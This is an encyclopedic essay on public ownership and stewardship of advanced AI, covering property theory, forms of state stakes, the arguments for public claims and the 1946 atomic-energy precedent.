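# Public Ownership and Stewardship of Advanced AI

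## What it means for the public to own or steward an AI system

Public ownership of advanced AI is the proposal that governments, or bodies acting for the public, should own, hold or direct the most capable AI systems. Two more familiar alternatives are to prohibit such systems and to license private companies to build and run them. "Advanced" or "frontier" systems here are the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their expected successors. Some proposals concern superintelligence, a hypothetical system that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

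The proposals range from giving the state a few per cent of a company's shares to making it illegal for anyone except a public body to possess a model above a set capability. Newspapers tend to call all of them "nationalization", which strictly means transferring a private company or asset into state ownership.

### How an advanced AI system comes about, and who holds it

To train an advanced AI system, a developer needs compute, meaning thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and a very large body of text, code, images and other data. Software feeds the data through an enormous mathematical function, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the function to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for solving problems and following instructions. The final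 numbers are the model weights. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with those files and enough compute can run the model.

Deployment means running a model for users. Most leading American developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers can use the model without having a copy of it. Other developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, and so give up most of their control over who uses them.

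In late 2026, private companies hold the most capable AI systems. The best-known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States. Some of them rent much of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so one firm may have the rights to a model while another has the machines it runs on.

Governments treat these systems as strategic mainly because of what they can do in security work. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model outperformed humans on some cybersecurity tasks, and at first it gave the model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's opinion essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that a company that withholds a model on such grounds has already accepted the premise of state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential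 for an ordinary product launch. The essay also cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's models were already being used in classified settings, the company and the Pentagon had quarrelled over who set the limits on their use. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

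The other motive is to avoid economic dependence. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) cites public funding for AI in India, the European Union, the Gulf and China, and interprets it as a common refusal to let economies, armies and public services depend on private or foreign AI.

### The rights that ownership bundles together

Asking whether the public should own an AI system means asking about several rights at once. The legal scholar A. M. Honoré set out the standard list in 1961, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* summarises its eleven "incidents". An owner may possess the thing and keep others away from it, use it, manage it by deciding who else may use it and how, take the income from it, and consume or destroy it. The owner is also secure against expropriation, can sell the thing or give it away, and holds it with no end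 date. Two incidents are burdens on the owner, who may not use the thing to harm others and may lose it to creditors to settle debts. Under the eleventh, which Honoré called residuary character, the thing returns to the owner once everyone else's lesser rights in it, such as a lease, have run out.

The developer of a closed model has nearly all of these. Its customers have a limited right to use the model. A cloud company that hosts the weights physically holds the disks, but an ordinary hosting contract gives it no right to run the model for itself.

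Legal philosophers disagree about what Honoré's list proves. Bundle theorists hold that property is only the set of entitlements the law grants, and that when several people hold different "sticks" from one bundle, it makes no sense to ask who the real owner is. Their critics reply that owning an umbrella or a car means much the same thing nearly everywhere, so the concept must have some content of its own. Model weights are far more like the bundle theorists' cases (airwaves, inventions, corporate stock) than like umbrellas. Exclusive possession, the first item on the list, is easy to arrange for an umbrella but hard for a file, because a thief can take a perfect copy and leave the original in place.

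The most important distinction for AI policy is between control rights and income rights. It comes from the philosopher John Christman, whose 1994 article is reviewed in Weithman (1995). Control rights are the rights to use, possess, manage, modify, alienate or destroy an asset. Income rights are the rights to earn income from it and to transfer it in exchange. Christman thought that control protects the owner's autonomy, while income rights reflect a society's decisions about how to distribute wealth. On this view, a tax does not violate the owner's income rights, because it determines the extent of those rights in the first place.

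Weithman objects that control rights and income rights cannot be cleanly separated. The right to run a business on one's land brings in income, but it also looks like a control right, since it is a way of using the land as one pleases. The same is true of the right to sell access to a model. He also applies Christman's point about tax to control rights, arguing that a rule against careless dumping of chemicals specifies a landowner's control rights rather than infringing them. If he is right, a government that forbids the release of a dangerous model might not be taking any of the developer's property.

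### Stewardship and the model of the trustee

A trustee can hold every right of ownership over an asset and still not be free to use it for personal ends. Under the international convention on trusts that the United Kingdom adopted in the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, a trust has three characteristics: the assets form a fund separate from the trustee's own estate; title to them is in the name of the trustee, or of someone acting for the trustee; and the trustee has both the power and the duty to manage them according to the terms of the trust, and must account for doing so. A trust may serve named beneficiaries or a specified purpose.

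Public stewardship, by analogy, means that a body holds or directs an AI system under a legal duty to act for the public. The analogy is loose in one respect, since a steward may direct a system without having title to it, but it is useful for explaining the duty. An ordinary owner may run a model for profit, for favours or for nothing, as long as it obeys the general law, whereas a steward needs a reason that falls within the terms of its stewardship, and somebody must be able to demand that reason.

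Official documents tend to treat public owners as stewards already. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), a non-binding standard from an organization of mostly rich democracies, describes states as owning companies on behalf of the general public, who are the ultimate shareholders. It also acknowledges that the link between the public and the company can be weak, because managers, a board, an ownership agency, ministries, the government and the legislature stand between them, each with interests of its own. A citizen who suspects a ministry of neglecting the public's interests often has no legal claim comparable to the one a private beneficiary can bring against a trustee.

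Remedies differ as well. Under the convention, beneficiaries may recover assets that a trustee has wrongly transferred to someone else, where the governing law provides for it. Nobody can recover weights in that sense once copies exist, so a steward's duties have to focus on preventing a breach.

### Four things a state could own

A state that acquires a model's weights can run the model, copy it, modify it, lend it or lock it away. It does not also acquire the computers needed to run the model or the people who could build a successor. Developers replace their best models within months, so any one set of weights loses value quickly. If the developer or anyone else keeps a copy, the state cannot stop them from using the model.

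Compute lasts longer than model weights and is much harder to hide or duplicate. A state that owns the data centres can decide who trains and runs models in them, and can cut off a user's access. Tenants keep their weights, their know-how and any profits left after rent. They can also leave if another provider has spare chips.

Buying the company means acquiring its model weights, any compute it owns, and its contracts, revenue and debts, but its staff can resign. The Cairo Review raises this problem about China, where the government could seize a leading laboratory more easily than the US government could. It says a seized laboratory that lost its best researchers or slowed its work might fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Buying one company also leaves its rivals operating as before.

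The last possibility is a share of the profits, through stock, a contract, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. This pays the public if the company prospers but gives the public no say over what the company builds. It may also pay nothing for years. Kalash notes that investors value many of these companies on hopes of future dominance, while their current business uses up capital and has uncertain returns.

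### The range of forms

The forms of public involvement run roughly as follows, from the least state involvement to the most.

| Form | What the state can decide | What the state earns |
|---|---|---|
| Control without title | Whatever a law or contract names, such as testing, access or release | Nothing beyond ordinary taxes |
| Non-voting shares | Nothing | Its portion of dividends and of any rise in value |
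| Voting shares | A vote on directors and major decisions; command of the company if the stake is large enough | The same |
| A public developer beside private ones | Everything about its own system, nothing about its rivals' | Any fees that it charges |
| Full takeover of a company | Everything about that company's systems | All of its profits and losses |
| Exclusive public holding | Everything about every system above the set capability | Any fees that it charges |

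A state in the first row of the table may have more control over a model than a state in the second, so control does not rise steadily down the rows. For this reason, some writers use the term "soft nationalization" for extensive state control over companies that stay in private hands. The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is a recent precedent for the second and third rows. Governments can hold such shares through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Kalash favors this arrangement, with voting rights capped or suspended, to keep the shareholding separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

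The last two rows differ more than they appear to. A takeover changes who owns one company, whereas exclusive public holding makes it an offence for anyone to possess such a system privately, whether they are a large firm, a start-up or a person with a downloaded copy.

The size of a government's shareholding is a poor guide to its control of a company, even in ordinary industries. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, Bortolotti and Faccio (2004) traced the ownership of 141 companies in developed economies that governments had wholly or partly sold to private investors before 1997. At the end of 2000, governments still controlled 62.4 per cent of them through large stakes, chains of other companies, and golden shares, which carry special powers such as a veto over acquisitions. At the end of 1996, the German state directly held only 1.77 per cent of the airline Lufthansa, but its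 total came to 50.70 per cent when Bortolotti and Faccio included votes held through a state bank, the railway, the post office's bank and other holders.

The headline figure uses a broad definition of government control that includes golden shares, even though a government that can only block a takeover has no say in what the company makes or charges. The OECD counts a golden share as control only if the powers it gives are broad enough.

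### Ten per cent of the shares, or a veto

Suppose State A holds 10 per cent of an AI company in non-voting shares, while State B holds no shares but must consent before the company releases a model. The company pays $4 billion in dividends one year, of which State A receives $400 million and State B receives nothing. It then plans to sell access to a new model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. State B can stop the sale, but State A can only object, as any member of the public can, and would still receive its share of any dividends from the sale.

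State A does not control the company under the OECD's test, because a minority stake counts only when something else gives the state effective control, and nothing else does so here. State B is harder to classify because a veto can give a state the "decisive influence" that counts as control, but influence through genuine regulation normally does not count. If a statute lets an agency block any developer's release on published safety grounds, and a court can review the refusal, State B is a regulator. If the veto applies only to this company and State B need not give reasons, it is close to being a controlling owner, since a government that can hold up every product can ask for other things in return for its consent.

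The United States came near State B's position in 2026, when the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review says the episode left it unclear who had the authority to decide on a release, and concludes that the contest is now over authority rather than ownership.

State B has the part of ownership that matters for keeping a dangerous system from the wrong users, while State A has the part that matters for preventing a few investors from collecting most of the gains. State B also has less power than an owner. It can block a release, but it cannot order the company to build a safer model, lower its prices or serve hospitals first. Unless the veto also covers internal use, the company may run the unreleased model for its own purposes. Economists who follow Oliver Hart's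 work on incomplete contracts consider the core of ownership to be the right to make decisions that no contract or rule covers. In this example, the company's directors and voting shareholders keep that right. Neither state is a steward until a law obliges it to use its dividends or its veto for the public.

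## Arguments for treating advanced AI as a public asset

An argument for giving the public dividends, as in State A, does not by itself justify giving it a veto, as in State B. The American debate of 2026 often conflated the two. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. The same month, President Trump said he was discussing ways to make the American public a partner in AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

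Supporters of treating advanced AI as a public asset rely on five arguments. Three of them, about AI's origins, its public funding and the distribution of its profits, support at most a public share of the income. The other two, about danger and legitimacy, concern who controls AI.

### Common origin

In a statement reproduced in Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs'*, Sanders says that AI's foundation is humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people, and that when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it. If humanity's accumulated work counts as a public resource, it follows that the public should share in the wealth AI generates.

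Few people dispute the facts about training. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has spoken of "the learnings of humanity", according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). But that essay, from a libertarian magazine, denies that these facts give the public a claim on AI. It argues that every new technology borrows from older ones, and that "influence does not create ownership". If borrowing gave the public a claim, the public would also have one on every novel and every medicine.

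One reply is that AI developers do more than absorb a culture. They copy works by the billion and sell a product that can compete with the people who made those works. This difference is real, but it seems to support the claims of particular rights holders rather than the public. If the copying is the wrong, developers owe the authors and publishers whose work they copied, and copyright law is the obvious way to seek payment, as The New York Times is already doing in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

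A better reply is that paying individuals would miss most of what people contributed together. Suppose ten million people wrote the text behind a model. If any one of them withdrew, the model would be practically unchanged, so a writer who bargained alone could ask for almost nothing, yet without all of them there would be no model. Payments based on each writer's separate effect would therefore add up to far less than the joint contribution is worth, and a collective claim could recover some of the difference. A collective claim could also cover works whose copyright has expired.

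Even so, no one knows how large the claim should be. The model would not exist without the engineers or the chips either, so showing that an input was essential doesn't establish whether its suppliers are due half the proceeds or a tenth. Sanders's fund would also belong only to Americans, although the "collective knowledge of humanity" includes the work of Brazilians and Nigerians. The argument therefore supports an international fund at least as well as an American one.

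Sanders compares his fund with those of Norway and Alaska, which are funded by oil revenue. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries behind such funds. One difference is that oil is gone once it is sold, so the public is being paid for something it has lost. Training AI on books doesn't use them up, so the public can still argue that the gains are divided unfairly, but not that it has lost a resource.

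If the argument is sound, it justifies a right to income but not control over AI. A farmer who supplies a bakery with flour may demand payment, but supplying the flour doesn't give the farmer a say over the bread. Sanders also says that the American people must be able to slow AI down, and he needs a different argument for that claim.

### Public investment

Taxpayers could have a stronger claim to AI than authors do, because they helped pay for its development. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Fortune's AI editor, who lists early AI development with the Manhattan Project and the space race as work that governments funded and largely directed. The US military also funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Today governments help developers with research grants, public data, power supplies and contracts. Kalash describes the sequence as public money,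 public risk and, increasingly, a public claim. The argument is that whoever pays for a venture and bears its risk is due part of the return.

These kinds of support differ in what the government gets in return. Governments mostly gave away the results of early research for anyone to build on. With a contract, the government buys a service. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a November 2025 essay from the newsletter of the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman, points to Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. It concedes that these sums are small beside the tens of billions that a company like OpenAI was spending. The essay also notes that OpenAI's finance chief had spoken that month of a government "backstop" for buying chips. A government that guaranteed loans for chips would bear the losses if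 the company failed, but without shares it would get no special return if the company prospered.

The usual objection is that subsidizing something does not give the state ownership of it. A student who attends university on a public grant may later owe taxes on a business, but does not owe the state a share of it. Reason cites Barack Obama's 2012 remark to business owners, "you didn't build that", and denies that roads and schools entitle a government to anyone's profits.

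Critics also question whether public money was decisive. The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, a 2023 opinion piece by a lobbyist at Americans for Tax Reform, recalls that Samuel Langley's federally funded flying machine fell into the Potomac in 1903, nine days before the Wright brothers flew a plane they had funded with $2,000 of their own money. The example is a poor guide to computing, because the same article traces the internet back to military work.

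In reply, supporters can say that the rule about subsidies is only a custom, and that the United States has already departed from it. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned a grant to Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, says the stake's value rose from $10 billion to $50 billion. The gain shows that the government made a good investment, but not that Intel owed it the shares. Reason complains that the government used money it had already promised.

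A government that offers new compute, cheap power or a guarantee can ask for shares in exchange, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline. Kalash cites reports that India might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI on this basis. But a government that asks for shares today because an agency funded a laboratory in 1970 is changing the terms of that funding after the fact. The investment argument therefore supports a right to income in proportion to the help, agreed when the help is given. An investor can also negotiate for votes as part of that agreement, but past help alone does not entitle it to them.

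### Distribution

The distributional argument concerns future income, and it would hold even if private investors had paid for everything and every author had been compensated. National income reaches people either as pay for work or as a return on things they own. In a hypothetical economy with an income of $100, workers receive $60 and owners receive $40. AI then replaces much of the work and raises total income by half, to $150, but wages fall by a quarter, to $45, and owners receive $105. If a few investors own most of the AI, most of the new income goes to them.

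Support for this argument crosses party lines. In *What AI nationalization could really look like*, Ufberg interviewed Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the center-right Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond does not endorse Sanders's tax and thinks an outright purchase of the companies is implausible, but he sees a plausible case for "nationalizing part of the upside" through a sovereign wealth fund. Trump's version might pay company dividends to Americans.

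The argument holds only if AI replaces labour on a large scale and its developers keep the resulting profits. But Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), which proposes turning the companies into national laboratories if they fail financially, points out that developers have very little time to recover the cost of training a model before a newer one replaces it. If competition keeps prices low, the gains will go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, and a fund that held shares only in developers would miss them.

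The standard objection to public ownership is that a government can collect the same income through taxes. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* calls broad-based taxes a more sensible response to concerns about AI than government ownership. If a company distributes a profit of $10 billion, a public fund with 20 per cent of the non-voting shares receives $2 billion, and so does a treasury that levies an extra 20 per cent tax on distributed profits. The tax can also apply to an insurer that replaces its clerks with software, and the government doesn't have to predict which developers will survive.

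Defenders of public shareholding argue that a company can shift taxable profits to another country but has to pay the public the same dividend per share as other shareholders. They add that shares gain value while a company is still reporting losses and owes little profit tax. Dolan, however, warns that public holdings may deter private capital and leave taxpayers exposed if the investments do badly. A later government could also sell the fund, just as it could repeal the tax.

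Neither instrument is better in every case, and a state can use both. If the forecasts come true, the argument establishes that the public should receive more of the income, but it gives no reason for the public to have a vote. The non-voting stakes that Kalash proposes fit this argument well. He suggests spending the returns on areas such as retraining, public compute and access to AI for schools.

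### Hazard

One argument for public control is based on two assumptions, that advanced AI could kill large numbers of people and that company shareholders lack the right incentives to prevent this. Shareholders gain if the company moves quickly, and they can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $1 trillion does $10 trillion of damage, other people bear at least $9 trillion of it. On this view, a body that answers to the people at risk should decide what happens to the technology.

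Ackerman (2026) makes the most militant case for this view in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to hold. He begins with draft legislation that Anthropic supports, which he says would have regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing as much as $1 billion in damage. Ackerman treats this threshold as permission for anything below it. That is a harsh reading, since a rule about when to block a release does not make smaller harms lawful. He is more persuasive when he objects that a company with a product to sell is helping to set the risk that everyone else must accept.

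He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. This forecast shows that an informed insider is worried, but it is not a measurement, and Ackerman allows that talk of apocalypse may be meant to inflate share prices. He asks whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. Only the first would make AI a weapon of mass destruction, while fraud would be a reason to prosecute executives.

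The 2025 essay in his newsletter makes a more careful argument that if AI is as vital to national security as its promoters claim, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires. This works against an executive who makes that claim when asking for public money, but it doesn't persuade someone who thought the claim was exaggerated all along.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) adds that the owners should receive nothing. He wrote it after readers, some of them thinking of France's costly nationalizations of the 1980s, mistook his column for a call to bail the companies out. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question". The danger an asset poses may be a reason for the state to take control of it, but it does not settle what the state should pay. For example, a government can remove explosives from a warehouse and still owe the owner their price.

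In 2023, Ufberg reports, the AI strategist Charles Jennings wanted to nationalize key parts of AI under a commission loosely modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American nuclear programme after the Second World War. He argued that AI is as radically new as nuclear energy and the atomic bomb were, and that some technologies are too powerful for private actors to govern alone. By June 2026 he was asking for something closer to drug approval, in which companies keep their systems and profits but must convince experts that a model is safe before releasing it. He still thought AI too powerful to leave to a few highly competitive chief executives.

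The Atomic Energy Commission is also the critics' favourite example. The Hill's article says the commission put weapons ahead of electricity, tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and made islands near Bikini Atoll uninhabitable. States also have their own reasons to hurry. The Pentagon justified its 2025 AI contracts by the need to keep an advantage over adversaries, so a state laboratory might face pressure from the military instead of from shareholders.

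This objection is serious, but it applies to some dangers more than others. The commission's record is evidence that a public operator can be reckless and secretive, especially when it judges its own safety. It is much weaker evidence that public ownership fails to stop weapons from spreading, since no private company acquired an atomic bomb. Public ownership may therefore help most against theft, sale and misuse by private parties, less against accidents, and hardly at all against a system that nobody can control.

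If sound, the hazard argument justifies control rights over testing, security and release. To justify exclusive public holding, a supporter must also show that private possession is dangerous even under inspection and that the state would be a safer holder. Ackerman asserts something like this, while Jennings, who began from the same fear, no longer calls for exclusive public holding. The argument does not support a public claim to income, because a state could guard a dangerous model at a loss.

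### Legitimacy

Even a perfectly safe AI system could give a few executives great power over others. Developers decide what their models will refuse to do, who may use the strongest versions and how quickly new ones arrive. If these decisions effectively bind everyone, ordinary democratic principles require the public to authorise them, but a company's board gets its authority only from shareholders. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) ask whether the public will have any meaningful say while a handful of companies remake work and public discourse. Sanders says the future of AI must not be decided "behind closed doors in Silicon Valley".

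Some executives sound partly persuaded. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying that it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, were a government project. He added that he did not know and that it did not seem very likely. In Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, says the industry has warmed to the state because companies want to shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances. Karp is not a neutral source, since Palantir is a large government contractor.

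The legitimacy argument is strongest for decisions that affect people who cannot opt out. A statute binds people whether they like it or not, while a customer can stop using a product. Reason gives the example of Facebook, which politicians in the 2010s wanted to treat as a public utility. The share of American teenagers using it then fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. Leaving is a good remedy for dissatisfied users, but it doesn't help a hospital that attackers shut down with a model it never bought, or a worker whose employer adopts one.

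Regulation can supply the authorisation for those decisions, though. A legislature can pass a law on releases, an agency can apply it, and voters can remove the legislators, all while the company stays private. Il Foglio makes a similar point about the Five Star Movement, an Italian party that wants state-run AI so that large technology companies do not sway public institutions. The newspaper notes that private Italian or European companies could also keep data under Italian governance and make systems secure and verifiable. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Senator Bernie Sanders's worry about democratic input and do not oppose public shareholding outright, but they think there are better ways to reach his goals.

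Supporters of ownership can reply with Hart's point that an owner decides whatever the rules leave open. Regulators may also come to favour the companies they supervise. R Street quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn's warning would seem to apply more strongly to a government that owned the companies.

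Public ownership also does not guarantee that the public has authorised the decisions made under it. Wilkins and Tucker, who favour public equity, concede that public debate played little or no role in the Trump administration's move into taking stakes in companies, which began with Intel. A minister who votes the state's shares without consulting anyone has no better mandate for that decision than a private director has. The argument therefore supports control rights over decisions that bind everyone, provided that a body answerable to the public exercises them. The state can obtain those rights through ownership or by statute.

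People also use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance, which is much easier to buy. Kalash argues that AI companies face a legitimacy crisis and that a limited public stake could give them political cover. Trump said more bluntly that if Americans share in AI's success, "they're going to like it better". He may be right, but people can welcome a dividend from a company whose decisions they never had a chance to approve.

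### When one shareholding has to do both jobs

Sanders's bill combines the two kinds of claim, since the fund's shares would both pay the public and carry votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. He can defend the payments with the arguments from origin, investment and distribution, and the votes with those from hazard and legitimacy.

A public fund that both profits from AI companies and has a say in their decisions can lose money by restraining them. Suppose the fund owns half of a company, and blocking a dangerous release would cut the company's value by $20 billion. The fund would lose $10 billion, and if it pays dividends to households, millions of voters may notice. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the holdings he expects the fund to receive would be worth $7 trillion only while investors believe that AI will keep growing.

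A public owner has one advantage over a private investor, because the citizens who would receive the dividends would also suffer the harm. A government that considered all the effects on its citizens would therefore weigh both. Officials may still give the harm too little weight, because the dividend arrives every year and the disaster may never come. A state that accepts both kinds of argument has reason to collect its income through non-voting shares and to give the power over releases to a body that earns nothing from those releases.

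## Regulating who controls advanced AI rather than whether it is built

A legislature that wants public power over dangerous AI has to choose between restricting whether it is built and restricting who controls it. A rule on building prohibits anyone, including the state, from training a system above a set capability. A rule on control allows such systems to exist but limits who may possess, run and direct them, so the same model can be lawful in one organisation's hands and unlawful in another's. Exclusive public holding is the strictest rule of this kind.

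Possessing, running and directing a model are separate acts. A cloud company may run a model for the developer that possesses the weights, while a customer directs it by typing instructions. A criminal with the customer's password can direct the model without having a copy, so a law that covered only possession would miss this kind of misuse.

For a private company, a rule on who may control advanced AI can have nearly the same effect as a ban on building it. A company that trains a model on its own machines possesses the weights as soon as training ends. If only a public body may possess them, the company can't lawfully train the model for itself, although it could do the work under contract on public computers and leave the weights there. The two rules differ more in their effect on the state, because a rule on control lets a public body build and use the system, while a ban on building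 does not.

### The case for regulating control

Proponents of regulating control argue that someone will probably build advanced AI whatever any one legislature decides, and that the harm it does will depend largely on who directs it. They conclude that the law should govern who holds and uses these systems.

Good evidence supports the forecast. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are explicitly trying to build AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. Governments have their own motives for building it. Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, expects that if the head of an American or Chinese security agency saw that the other country might pull far ahead in military AI, they would choose to race, even at the risk of losing control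 of the result.

But Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says in an interview published by Tom Reed that one could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough to slow development. His list includes the heads of the laboratories, the leaders of a couple of countries and potentially some people in China. He adds that the laboratory heads do not want to hear this, because they will consider only steps that their rivals take too. If each developer builds advanced AI because it expects the others to, the forecast that it will be built depends partly on the developers' own choices.

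The forecast that advanced AI will be built eventually is also more convincing for one country than for several acting together. The French parliament can't stop a laboratory in California, so it may reasonably treat the laboratory's work as given. Together, the United States and China could stop most of the leading developers. Even a ten-year delay could be worthwhile, since researchers might use it to make the systems safer. The forecast is therefore a weak argument against restricting whether advanced AI is built, though it is a good reason to have rules on who controls it ready in case the restrictions fail.

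The claim about harm is clearly true of deliberate misuse. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital or an extortionist, depending on who directs it. The claim is less clearly true of other dangers. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, rate the dangers of several possible futures. They give private development under light regulation a high risk of misuse and of people losing control of AI, and a medium risk of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. For a US government project that races for global dominance, they rate the risk of misuse as low, but the risk of losing control stays high and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule rise to high.

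These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the project they cover includes an arms race as well as a change of owner. They still support the point that public ownership helps far more against misuse than against a system that nobody can control. It also matters which government holds the system. Guerreschi expects that if anyone can control a superintelligence, it will be the leaders of whichever state has power over its developer. If harm depends on who directs the system, that is a reason to choose the holder carefully, but not necessarily a reason to choose a state.

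### Why the planners of 1946 wanted an authority to own the dangerous work

Atomic energy provides a detailed precedent for regulating possession by law. In January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere.

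Work on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* started from the plan most people favoured at the time, under which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The report unanimously rejects this plan. The main technical difficulty was that peaceful and military work are the same for much of their course. A reactor that makes power also makes plutonium, so an inspector who finds one learns little about what its owner intends.

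Inspectors would also have to know as much about a fast-changing field as the people they inspected, because they could not search intelligently for techniques they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. They cited an estimate that guarding one uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments and accounts. Above all, nations that ran their own plants would suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat.

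Under the consultants' alternative, an Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that produced bomb material, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Licensed nations and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and operate small research reactors. The Authority would lease them fuel that it had "denatured", or altered so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. The Authority would still own the fuel, and its staff would have access to any place that used it.

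Under this arrangement, inspectors don't have to discover the purpose of each uranium mine, as they would if nations could mine for peaceful purposes. Only the Authority may mine uranium, so any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light" that needed no further evidence. They also expected the Authority's own research to keep its staff expert enough to recognise new dangers, which a mere police force would soon fail to do.

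The same reasoning applies quite well to AI. A training run for a model that designs medicines may look much like one for a model that designs poisons, and often one model can do both. An inspector who had to establish what a company meant to do with such a model would face the problem the consultants described. If the law allowed only a public body to possess such a model, the inspector would need to show only that the company had one.

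Nobody has tested the full plan. The United States proposed a version of it, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, but Soviet opposition defeated it. Later history suggests that the consultants were too pessimistic about inspection, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected national nuclear programmes for decades and only a few states have acquired bombs. But North Korea built a bomb after years of dealing with inspectors, and the fear that peaceful programmes can hide military ones persists.

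### From state title to private licences

The United States did adopt the ownership rule at home. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all existing and future "fissionable material" in the country, which meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission found could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. After sixty days, it became unlawful to possess or transfer this material without the Commission's authorisation.

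The Act let others hold fissionable material, but only the Commission could own it. The Commission could lend material to researchers, hospitals and licensed users, but never enough for any one of them to make a bomb, and it had to recall the material from anyone who broke its safety rules. A laboratory that produced plutonium in its research might be allowed to keep it on the premises, though the Commission owned it. The Commission also owned every production plant except research facilities too small to make enough material for a weapon within a reasonable time. Private contractors could run its plants, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without approval.

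Congress promised just compensation to people whose material it took, whereas Ackerman wants AI companies to be seized without compensation. Congress also did not give the Commission title to all uranium. A private company could still mine ore, but it needed a licence to transfer any significant amount after taking it out of the ground.

The state's exclusive title to nuclear fuel lasted eighteen years. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress created commercial licences for private reactors but kept government title to the fuel, which it found essential to the common defence. In 1964 it repealed that finding and let private companies own the fuel as well. But under the lasting rule, as the legal publisher ELR summarises it in *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, nobody may make, acquire, possess or use a nuclear production or utilisation facility without a licence,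 apart from limited exceptions.

Government ownership may never have been necessary, since Congress gave it up and kept control through licences. Or it may have been useful early on, when officials knew little about the technology and had no experienced regulator. The 1946 Act gives some support to the second reading, because Congress wrote in it that nobody could yet determine the effects of atomic energy and that any law on it would need revision. A government could likewise take exclusive possession of advanced AI for a period, then license private holders once it had learned how to inspect them.

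American ownership did not stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons, however. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, while the 1946 Act was in force. A national rule on control governs who holds a technology within one country, which is why the consultants had wanted an international owner.

### How uranium differs from model weights

Barnard and colleagues thought their plan was feasible because the problem had boundaries. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, it occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, and in 1946 it had few commercial uses. They said protection would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

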